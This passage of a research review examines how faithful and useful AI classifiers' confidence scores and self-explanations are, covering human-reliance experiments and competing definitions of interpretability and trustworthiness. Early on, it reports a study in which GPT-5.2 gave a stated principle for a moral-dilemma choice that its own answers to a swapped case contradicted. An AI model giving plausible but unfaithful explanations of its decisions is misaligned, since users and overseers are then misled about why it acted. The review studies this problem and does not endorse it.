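Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with gains from 11% to 37%. Random variation in the answers limits the possible gain, but it doesn't explain most of the shortfall from 100%. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36%, while perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have given 78%.

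They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 in place of GPT-5. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, so most of it came from having a good argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it. The difference of a few points, which appeared in all five families, is the evidence that a model's explanation contains information about its own decision that a model from another family couldn't supply.

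Between 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, a car could go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. GPT-5.2 therefore can't have decided the first case on that principle, but a reader would have had no reason to doubt its explanation.

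The main tests covered health, business and ethics, using cases built from tables of facts. None involved sentiment. A review isn't written as a list of features, so the gain might be quite different for reviews. The gains varied between subjects, from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that a model writes about itself. Asking for a reason may change the decision. For example, a model might label a review "neutral" when asked only for a label, but "negative" when asked for a reason first. An explanation of the second answer needn't apply to the first. Users should at least test the prompt they intend to use.

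Training can make a model's explanations more faithful. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), models had to explain a classification in a single word, for example by naming the most important word in the text. The researchers created training examples with a method that estimates each word's importance, much as LIME does. Faithfulness rose in almost all the tasks, including for styles of explanation that the training hadn't covered. However, a model could also learn the mistakes of the method that produced its training examples.

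### How accurate are the labels now?

The SenticNet 8 comparisons used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023. In results from 2026, language models performed roughly as well as classifiers trained for the task.

*NEPSEE* (2026) compared large language models with trained classifiers on Nepali sentences with three possible labels, using the average F1 score across the labels. Three commercial language models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.882 and 0.896 without any labelled Nepali examples. Two fine-tuned transformers scored 0.867 and 0.877, and the best classifier based on word counts scored 0.766. The language models' lead over the transformers is small, and Claude had a slight advantage because it saw other test sentences alongside each one.

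Specialised classifiers still outperform prompted language models on some tasks. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), fine-tuned versions of BERTurk, a Turkish BERT, were better at classifying sentiment in Turkish text.

For English financial news, Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, compared twelve systems on 2,264 sentences:

| System | Accuracy |
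|---|---|
| VADER | 57.1% |
| Financial word list | 64.3% |
| FinBERT-Tone (specialised transformer) | 91.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (general language model) | 92.1% |

Four other specialised transformers scored between 97.2% and 99.9%, but at least two had trained on the test sentences. The sentences were also easy, because the dataset included only those that all the human annotators labelled the same way. About 61% were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten VADER. Qwen 2.5, with three billion weights, is tiny by current standards and was already old when the study appeared. The draft reports that Claude did about as well as the open models, which suggests there isn't much left to gain on sentences this clear.

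High accuracy makes a classifier's confidence scores both less urgent and harder to evaluate. A classifier that gets 95% of its labels right makes about ten mistakes in 200 reviews, which is too few to show reliably whether "high" confidence labels are correct more often than "medium" ones.

### Useful without being faithful

It is still reasonable to ask a model for its confidence and reasons. Weitl-Harms and Hastings propose using the confidence levels to decide which opinions a person should read. The levels needn't match particular percentages for this, as long as mistakes are more common at the lower levels. They also suggest checking whether several models agree with high confidence. Boustanifar and Mansouri's results support using several models more than they support using stated confidence. From their figures, the reliability of a sentiment ranking is about 0.82 with one model and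 0.97 with the average of seven, but adding the models' stated confidence gave no further help.

A written reason can also help a reader check a label, even if it doesn't show what caused the model to choose that label. In the student survey, one person chose the word "fun" and explained that it was fun to work out why a spaceship was misbehaving. An earlier word-list analysis scored this comment as slightly negative because words like "problem" and "not" outweighed "fun" and "solve". If a language model labels the comment positive and quotes the student saying that solving the problem was fun, a reader can check the quotation against the comment and see that the label is right.

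The same reader learns much less from the model's stated reason about how it will label the next comment. To predict how a classifier will treat new texts, or to find out whether it treats two groups of people differently, the reader needs to know what caused the label. Mayne and colleagues argue that the explanations are worth using alongside other methods for these purposes, since they improve predictions on average, and early experiments suggest that they help more when the model's stated confidence is higher. They also warn that an average gain may not be enough where a single failure would be serious. To check whether its classifier marks down complaints written in dialect, a company would do better to rewrite some of the complaints in standard English and compare the labels than to ask the model for its reasons.

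## What people do with a classifier's confidence and explanations

When a classifier advises and a person decides, confidence scores and explanations are useful if they help the person spot the classifier's mistakes. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists over-reliance and under-reliance among the measures used in experiments.

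If a classifier labels 50 reviews as positive or negative and gets 42 right, a person who accepts every label also scores 84%. With only two possible labels, the person can beat that score only by overruling more wrong labels than right ones. Overruling five wrong labels and five right ones leaves the score at 84%. Overruling six of the eight wrong labels and two of the right ones raises it to 46 correct, or 92%.

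### Confidence with and without explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people do this. Online workers judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions in the style of the American law-school admission test. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model advised them.

The study used texts chosen so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. In earlier studies, the AI had usually been much more accurate than the people it advised. In one of these, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score in that study, even if they never noticed any of the AI's mistakes.

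For each kind of review, there were six groups:

- People with no help.
- People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score.
- People who also saw highlighted words that supported the AI's answer.
- People who saw highlighted words for both "positive" and "negative".
- People who saw words for one label when the AI's confidence was high and for both when it was low (the "adaptive" version).
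- People who saw the adaptive version with phrases that one of the researchers had chosen.

LIME supplied the highlighted words in the other explanation groups. For the law questions, the researchers prepared all the explanations as short written arguments, so there were only five groups. Participants learned the right answer after every item. On the reviews, they could earn a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by accepting every answer the classifier gave.

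The paper gives 1,626 as the number of people recruited, before screening, but this is probably the number who finished, because 17 groups of nearly 100 people each add up to about that many.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI's answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 84% | 82% | 89% |
| Book reviews | 84% | 88% | About 90% |
| Law questions | 65% | 58% | About 70% |

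(The unaided scores for books and law questions come from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data. The last column for those two tasks follows from the gains that Bansal and colleagues report.)

People with the AI's answer and confidence score therefore did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. Explanations didn't reliably add to that. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared each review group with the same benchmark. From their figures, these are the approximate differences from confidence alone, in percentage points:

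| Explanation added | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Words for the AI's answer | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Words for both labels | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| Adaptive, words from LIME | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Adaptive, phrases from a researcher | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Bansal and colleagues found no significant improvement from any of the explanations, on the reviews or the law questions.

Every group that got advice also saw the confidence score, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the score from the benefit of the AI's answer. The score was informative for both kinds of review, since the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was highest and on only 18 of the other 25. A person who accepted the AI's answers on the 25 high-confidence reviews, then judged the other 25 alone and got 22 right, would score 92%.

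Of the 409 participants who described how they had used the AI, 22% mentioned its confidence. One wrote, "If Marvin [the AI] was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." Only 17 participants said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they had used the highlighted words to skim the review.

### More agreement, right or wrong

On beer reviews and law questions, explaining only the answer the AI chose made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. An AI with 84% accuracy is right about five times as often as it is wrong, so a 1-point gain in people's accuracy when the AI is right offsets a loss of about 5 points when it is wrong.

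The exception was book reviews, where the same kind of explanation improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews, so participants learned to rely on it less. In the written accounts, 30% of the book group said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law questions.

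Advice that helps people on average can still make them do worse when it is wrong. The AI got 23 of the 120 reviews and questions wrong, and according to *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people with its advice did worse than people without it on all 23.

A higher acceptance rate can easily look like better judgement. Berger and colleagues separate the two with a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise:

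d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

*H* is the share of right advice that people accept, and *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept. Both include only cases where the person would otherwise have disagreed with the AI. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong, while a higher *c* means they are more reluctant to take any advice, whether right or wrong.

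Across ten datasets, including the beer and book reviews, people accepted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 0.43 and a *c* of 0.63. If an explanation raised those shares to 50% and 33%, d′ would be almost the same, at 0.44, but *c* would fall to 0.22. People would accept much more advice without getting better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Their scores would still rise if the AI was more accurate than they were.

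Explanations had no clear overall effect on either number in the four datasets that included them. Berger and colleagues got better results without showing anyone the AI's answer. In their method, a person and the AI judge each text separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. On book reviews, this was 2.2 points more accurate than showing people the AI's answer and confidence, but on beer reviews the gain was only 0.3 points. The method needs a second person for 22% of the book reviews and 30% of the beer reviews, but no confidence scores or explanations.

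### Certainty scores that don't track the truth

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied confidence and explanations independently. They gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and two documents to consult. Participants could use the verdict or decide the claim needed more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation.

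Half of the verdicts were wrong, and the percentage was high just as often for wrong verdicts as for right ones. It was therefore useless as a guide to which verdicts to accept, but people followed it anyway:

| AI's verdict | Share of cases where people used it |
|---|---|
| Right | 73.4% |
| Wrong | 35.7% |
| High certainty | 62.6% |
| Low certainty | 46.5% |

A score can thus influence people whether or not it is calibrated. Warren and colleagues calculated certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Certainty could therefore be below 50%, even though the more likely of two verdicts should have a probability of at least 50%. One claim about windmills, for example, had the verdict "false" with 31% certainty. Participants would have had no way to tell from the display that 31% wasn't the chance of the verdict being right.

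The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. This may be because people without explanations were more likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55–57% in the other groups), where they could learn what an explanation would have told them.

When people can't easily check the answer, a longer explanation may be more persuasive. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people labelled news articles as left, centre or right before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. The odds that people changed their answer were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one, so if 10% had switched with a brief explanation, about 25% would have switched with a detailed one. People also became more confident, whether or not GPT-4's label matched the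 reference label. But the reference label described the publisher's politics, and a left-wing newspaper can print a neutral article, so some of the GPT-4 labels counted as wrong may have been right.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted known outcomes, such as whether a student had passed a course, which gave the study a clearer standard of correctness. The inputs were tables of facts instead of texts. Written explanations from GPT-4o made people follow its predictions more often, whether those were right or wrong, and didn't make their decisions more accurate.

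### When explanations help

Some experiments do find that explanations help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, but the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connect a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis behind them. With citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. However, these ratings came from two separate experiments, and people may not act on their ratings.

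Explanations that show similar past cases can also help people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier user study by Chen and colleagues that compared such explanations with highlighted features. One of the study's two tasks used a bag-of-words text classifier. Only the similar cases improved people's overall performance in either task.

These explanations all give people something to check the AI's answer against. Highlighting "horrible" in a beer review helps little with this, since a participant who has read the review has already seen the word. A citation or a similar case can show that an answer is wrong even to someone who had no opinion about it before.

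Another option is to tell people where an AI tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who judged reviews with an AI's help did significantly better than people working without it only if they also got such descriptions. Even then, they were less accurate than the AI alone, so part of the benefit may have come from following it more often.

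### What a user experiment can measure

In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers who propose a new explanation method should test whether it helps people trust a system as much as the system deserves. They say computer scientists often just claim that people can understand a method, or test it on very few people. They accept that a large study of every method isn't feasible, and suggest testing representative ones, including specialised methods whose problems a study of LIME wouldn't reveal.

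Their own experiment shows how hard it is to design such a test. They gave 100 people a visual explanation of two image classifiers, told them both were equally accurate, and found that people put more trust in the one with fewer uncertain cases. The researchers regarded that classifier as better, but people who trust whatever looks certain would have made the same choice. A stronger test would include a classifier that is certain and often wrong, as Warren and colleagues did with individual verdicts.

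People's opinions of an explanation are even weaker evidence. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, 53% of participants found the researcher's phrases useful, compared with 38% for LIME's words in the same adaptive format. The researcher had picked phrases that would convince a reader, without regard to what RoBERTa had used, and they didn't lead to significantly better decisions. Opinions can also depend on what users can do. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) used a text classifier with highlighted words to study how the chance to give feedback affects people's view of a system.

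People's decisions are better evidence than their opinions of whether an explanation is useful, but they don't show whether it is faithful. A faithful explanation can fail to help because the reader already knows what it contains, as with the highlighted words in a review, while an unfaithful one can raise accuracy by persuading people to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are. The same classifier and explanations could also help beginners but make no difference to experts.

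Researchers can check a classifier's calibration without participants. An experiment with participants can also show whether people notice the confidence score, understand it and act on it. People may ignore a calibrated score because of the display or the instructions, but that doesn't make the score any less calibrated.

Interpretability depends on what a person can follow. Researchers could test it by counting how many participants can work out VADER's scores for new sentences by hand. This would measure a property of the system, at least for readers with the same background. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study instead had to decide whether a review was positive, which they could do without knowing how RoBERTa had reached its answer.

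## How standards and other researchers divide the same terms

Counting how many people can work out a classifier's output by hand tests interpretability only if the word means that people can follow the steps. Not everyone uses it that way, and SenticNet's makers haven't always done so. In July 2025, SenticNet's research page called the system interpretable because the step from words to primitives is transparent, and explainable because it links outputs to emotions and input concepts. In the same month, the website of the SenticNet company, a university spin-off that sells sentiment analysis to businesses, gave the two definitions the other way round. Both pages defined "trustworthy" by the confidence score.

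A customer might never notice the difference in wording, since SenticNet claims both properties, but it matters for a system that has only one of them. Leaving emotions aside, a fine-tuned transformer with a faithful list of important words would be explainable by the research page's wording and interpretable by the company's.

On the same pages, SenticNet's researchers also write that semantic networks encode meaning "in an explainable way", which refers to how readable the stored knowledge is. The company also calls its depression-detection service explainable. That service uses a neural network with attention, so if the reasons it gives are attention weights, the dispute over what such weights explain applies to them.

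### Three kinds of transparency

"Interpretable" covers several properties even before anyone contrasts it with "explainable". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers often claimed interpretability without defining it, and proposed more specific terms. Lipton separates transparency, which means some understanding of how a model works, from post hoc interpretability, which means useful information that may not show how it works. Transparency comes in three forms:

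- A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it at once, and so work through every calculation for an input in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the method that trained it, for example well enough to prove that training will always reach the same solution.

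A person can't take in VADER's 7,500 entries at once but can score a single sentence. Lipton allows for this difference by suggesting that simulatability may need two versions, one for the size of the model and one for the work each input takes.

SenticNet 7's finished graph is fairly decomposable, since its primitives have names and definitions. But the graph was built partly with a neural network and a random search, so its construction lacks algorithmic transparency. This is a more precise criticism of the claim that SenticNet 7 is "fully transparent" than calling it only partly interpretable.

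Knowledge-based systems also have no automatic advantage under Lipton's terms. Long rule lists, deep decision trees and linear models with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Readable numbers can also be misleading. In Lipton's example, a model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include features such as old age. Similarly, the weight of "bad" in a bag-of-words classifier could change if somebody added "not bad" as a separate entry, and a reader who saw only that weight wouldn't know why.

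Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as an "ill-defined concept". It keeps Lipton's three terms but changes the meaning of algorithmic transparency, which now means that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Read literally, that would include any neural network with published weights, whereas Lipton used deep learning as his example of a method without algorithmic transparency. The 2026 paper also uses "post-hoc explainability" for what Lipton called post hoc interpretability.

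### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Lipton counts LIME's word scores as one form of interpretability. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, contrasts interpretability with methods like LIME, in which a second model explains a black box. A black box is a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. Rudin doesn't think one definition of interpretability can suit every field, but says an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject.

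Secrecy alone can therefore turn a readable classifier into a black box. The SenticNet company sells access to a polarity service that combines the knowledge base with neural networks. The service would be a black box to a customer who saw only its labels, no matter how clear the graph behind them was.

Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that closely matches a model's predictions can still misdescribe how the model works. COMPAS is a secret program that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses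 race could imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS never used race. Rudin would call such a result a "summary of predictions" or a "trend" instead of an explanation.

Similarly, a review classifier might use only the word "refund", while an explanation based on "broken" matches most of the classifier's labels because customers often use the two words together.

This argument is most convincing against explanations meant to imitate a model. An explanation can also be a true statement about one text, which doesn't have to imitate anything. For example, if deleting "horrible" changes a review's label from negative to positive, that is a fact about the classifier, even if it reveals little about the rest of the network.

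The emotions SenticNet 7 reports are a step in its own calculation, so it isn't an explained black box in Rudin's sense. Rudin says interpretable models supply their own faithful explanations, so calling the parts of SenticNet 7 that people can follow "explainable" would add nothing to calling them "interpretable".

### How a system works and why it gave an output

NIST, the American standards body, defines both words in its *AI Risk Management Framework*. According to JD Supra's *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance*, a system is explainable if someone can explain how it operates. It is interpretable if someone can explain its outputs in relation to its purpose, including why it made a particular prediction. Credo AI, an AI governance company, has this the other way round: for Credo AI, interpretability describes how a system made a decision and explainability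 describes why. SenticNet's two pages roughly match one side each:

| | Word for how the system works | Word for why it gave this output |
|---|---|---|
| SenticNet's research page | Interpretable | Explainable |
| Credo AI | Interpretable | Explainable |
| SenticNet's company page | Explainable | Interpretable |
| NIST's framework | Explainable | Interpretable |

NIST's idea of interpretability matches only partly, because it also includes the user. David Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NIST, 2021) draws on experimental psychology to argue that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements. In his account, users interpret an output by relating it to the system's purpose and to their goals and values. A NIST (2021) draft on types of AI risk similarly describes interpretability as whether people can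 use the output to make a meaningful decision.

Under these definitions, VADER is explainable because anyone with the code can explain how it gets 0.4404 for "The book was good." But people mistake that number for a probability, so VADER isn't very interpretable. Replacing the number with the words "mildly positive" would make it more interpretable in NIST's sense without changing the word list or the rules.

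European law uses "interpret" in much the same way as NIST. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The international standard for AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way that people can understand. The wording on SenticNet's research page is similar but also includes emotions.

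### What trustworthiness includes

SenticNet's makers list trustworthiness beside interpretability and explainability, while NIST treats those two as parts of trustworthiness. Under NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a trustworthy system is reliable, safe, resistant to attack, transparent, accountable, explainable and interpretable, and it protects privacy and keeps harmful bias under control. These characteristics affect one another. NIST calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable, so a calibrated transformer that gives no reasons for its classifications would fall short of NIST's description of a trustworthy system.

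The European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI are just as broad. Their seven requirements include human oversight, privacy, fairness and the well-being of society. Explainability comes under transparency, and accuracy comes under technical robustness. The guidelines mention something like a confidence score, but only as a detail within one requirement. A system that can't avoid occasional errors should be able to indicate how likely they are. ISO/IEC 22989 has no fixed list and defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way.

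NIST's list may change. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

Confidence can also belong to explainability. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, another NIST report, propose four principles for systems that need to be explainable:

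1. The system gives reasons for its outputs or its process.
2. The intended users can understand those reasons.
3. The reasons correctly reflect what the system did.
4. The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" calls its fourth principle "knowledge limits" and illustrates it with a program that identifies birds in photographs. If somebody uploads a picture of an apple, the program should reply that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the program should explain that it can't name the species because of the blur.

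Printing a confidence score doesn't satisfy this principle, because the program also has to withhold its answer when the score is too low. A softmax score may not help with an input like the apple, because a classifier with only the labels "positive" and "negative" has to divide 100% between them, even if the text is a train timetable. VADER labels "But then it breaks" neutral because none of the words are in its lexicon. "No listed words found" would be a better output and easy to add.

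### Trust in a particular contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trustworthiness in relation to a contract, meaning some stated behaviour that the user expects. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Each of the European requirements could serve as a contract, and a model could keep one while breaking another.

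A contract about correctness involves more than average accuracy. Suppose a program sorts equal numbers of news reports and opinion columns into ten topics. It labels 95% of the reports correctly but only 5% of the columns, so its overall accuracy is 50%. A user who knows only the overall figure can't rely on any label, but one who knows the pattern can rely on the labels for news reports, even though the program is no better. Jacovi and colleagues note that calibrated probabilities can have the same effect, because they help users anticipate which labels are correct.

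SenticNet 7's confidence score implies a contract of this kind, but there is no public evidence that the system can fulfil it. The contract also has to specify the context, because the transformers that Piccolo and colleagues tested would come closer to fulfilling it on posts from the dataset they were trained on than on posts from other datasets.

Trust is separate from trustworthiness, since people can trust a model that doesn't deserve it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. If users trust a good model because of its attractive interface, their trust is unwarranted, even though the model keeps the contract.

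They suggest testing this by measuring how much people trust a model, changing how well it works, and measuring their trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Researchers could apply this to a confidence score by shuffling the percentages between labels halfway through an experiment and checking whether people still followed the high ones. Warren and colleagues' participants showed unwarranted trust by this definition, because they followed high certainty scores that were unrelated to the truth.

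In this field, "calibrated" can also describe users whose trust matches what a system can do, as in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023). A classifier's scores can be calibrated even when its users trust it too much or too little.

### Is a confidence score enough?

A confidence score falls far short of making a system trustworthy by NIST's or the EU's standards. Surana's toxicity classifier was well calibrated overall but made many more mistakes on comments that mentioned white people than on comments that mentioned no identity group. A calibrated classifier could also leak private messages to strangers. Few people would call either classifier trustworthy, but neither problem would show up in the confidence scores.

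Lipton writes that people who hand a task over to a model may care about which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. They lose nothing by relying on a model that makes mistakes only where people do, but if it misreads sentences that anyone would understand, there may always be a reason to keep a person involved. Two classifiers with equally well-calibrated scores can differ in which cases they get wrong.

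The best defence of the narrow definition is that it makes trustworthiness measurable. Two testers who use the same texts and bins will calculate the same calibration error for a classifier, and that error does not change when a government revises its list of trustworthiness characteristics. NIST's framework has no comparable single figure, because it covers properties as different as privacy and accuracy, and organisations have to decide how to balance them. In its playbook, NIST tells organisations to document any of these characteristics that they will not or cannot measure.

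But being easy to measure doesn't justify giving a property a broader name. "Calibrated" would describe it just as well, without suggesting that the system is also fair or private. Anyone who wants to keep the word "trustworthy" can follow Jacovi and colleagues and state the contract, for example "trustworthy about how often its labels are right". Even that claim needs a calibration test to support it. SenticNet's definition requires only that a score be present, so the objection fully applies to it.

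### One property or two?

One could also object that "interpretable" and "explainable" are two names for the same thing. In simple systems, the two differ little. VADER's word scores, for example, are both the steps of the calculation and the reasons for the result. Phillips and colleagues say that when people can read a model directly, the model itself is the explanation. Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model leads to the same conclusion.

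Users rarely need a complete explanation. Tung and colleagues changed a BERT classifier's labels using words that LIME had highlighted, without following any of the network's calculations. So an explanation can give some of the true reasons for a classifier's labels even when people can't follow how it computes them.

A person can also follow every step of a classifier's computation and still lack a useful reason for the result. Suppose a long review contains 100 words that a bag-of-words classifier has weights for. A reader can add up the weights and get the classifier's label, but knowing that the sum exceeds a threshold explains little. A list of the five largest weights would be more helpful, though it would leave out 95 words that also counted. Phillips and colleagues describe the same conflict between how accurately an explanation reflects the process and how well its audience understands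 it.

The two properties also need different tests. Nobody could work out by hand which label a transformer will assign, but its explanations might still pass the word-deletion test on many texts.

NIST and Credo AI both separate how a system works from why it gave an output and disagree only over the names, so they support the distinction too. Broniatowski's account also covers what the output means to the person who has to act on it, which neither of SenticNet's definitions does. A hotel manager might know exactly how a program calculated that a review was negative, and that the reason was the word "noise", but still not know whether to offer the guest a refund.
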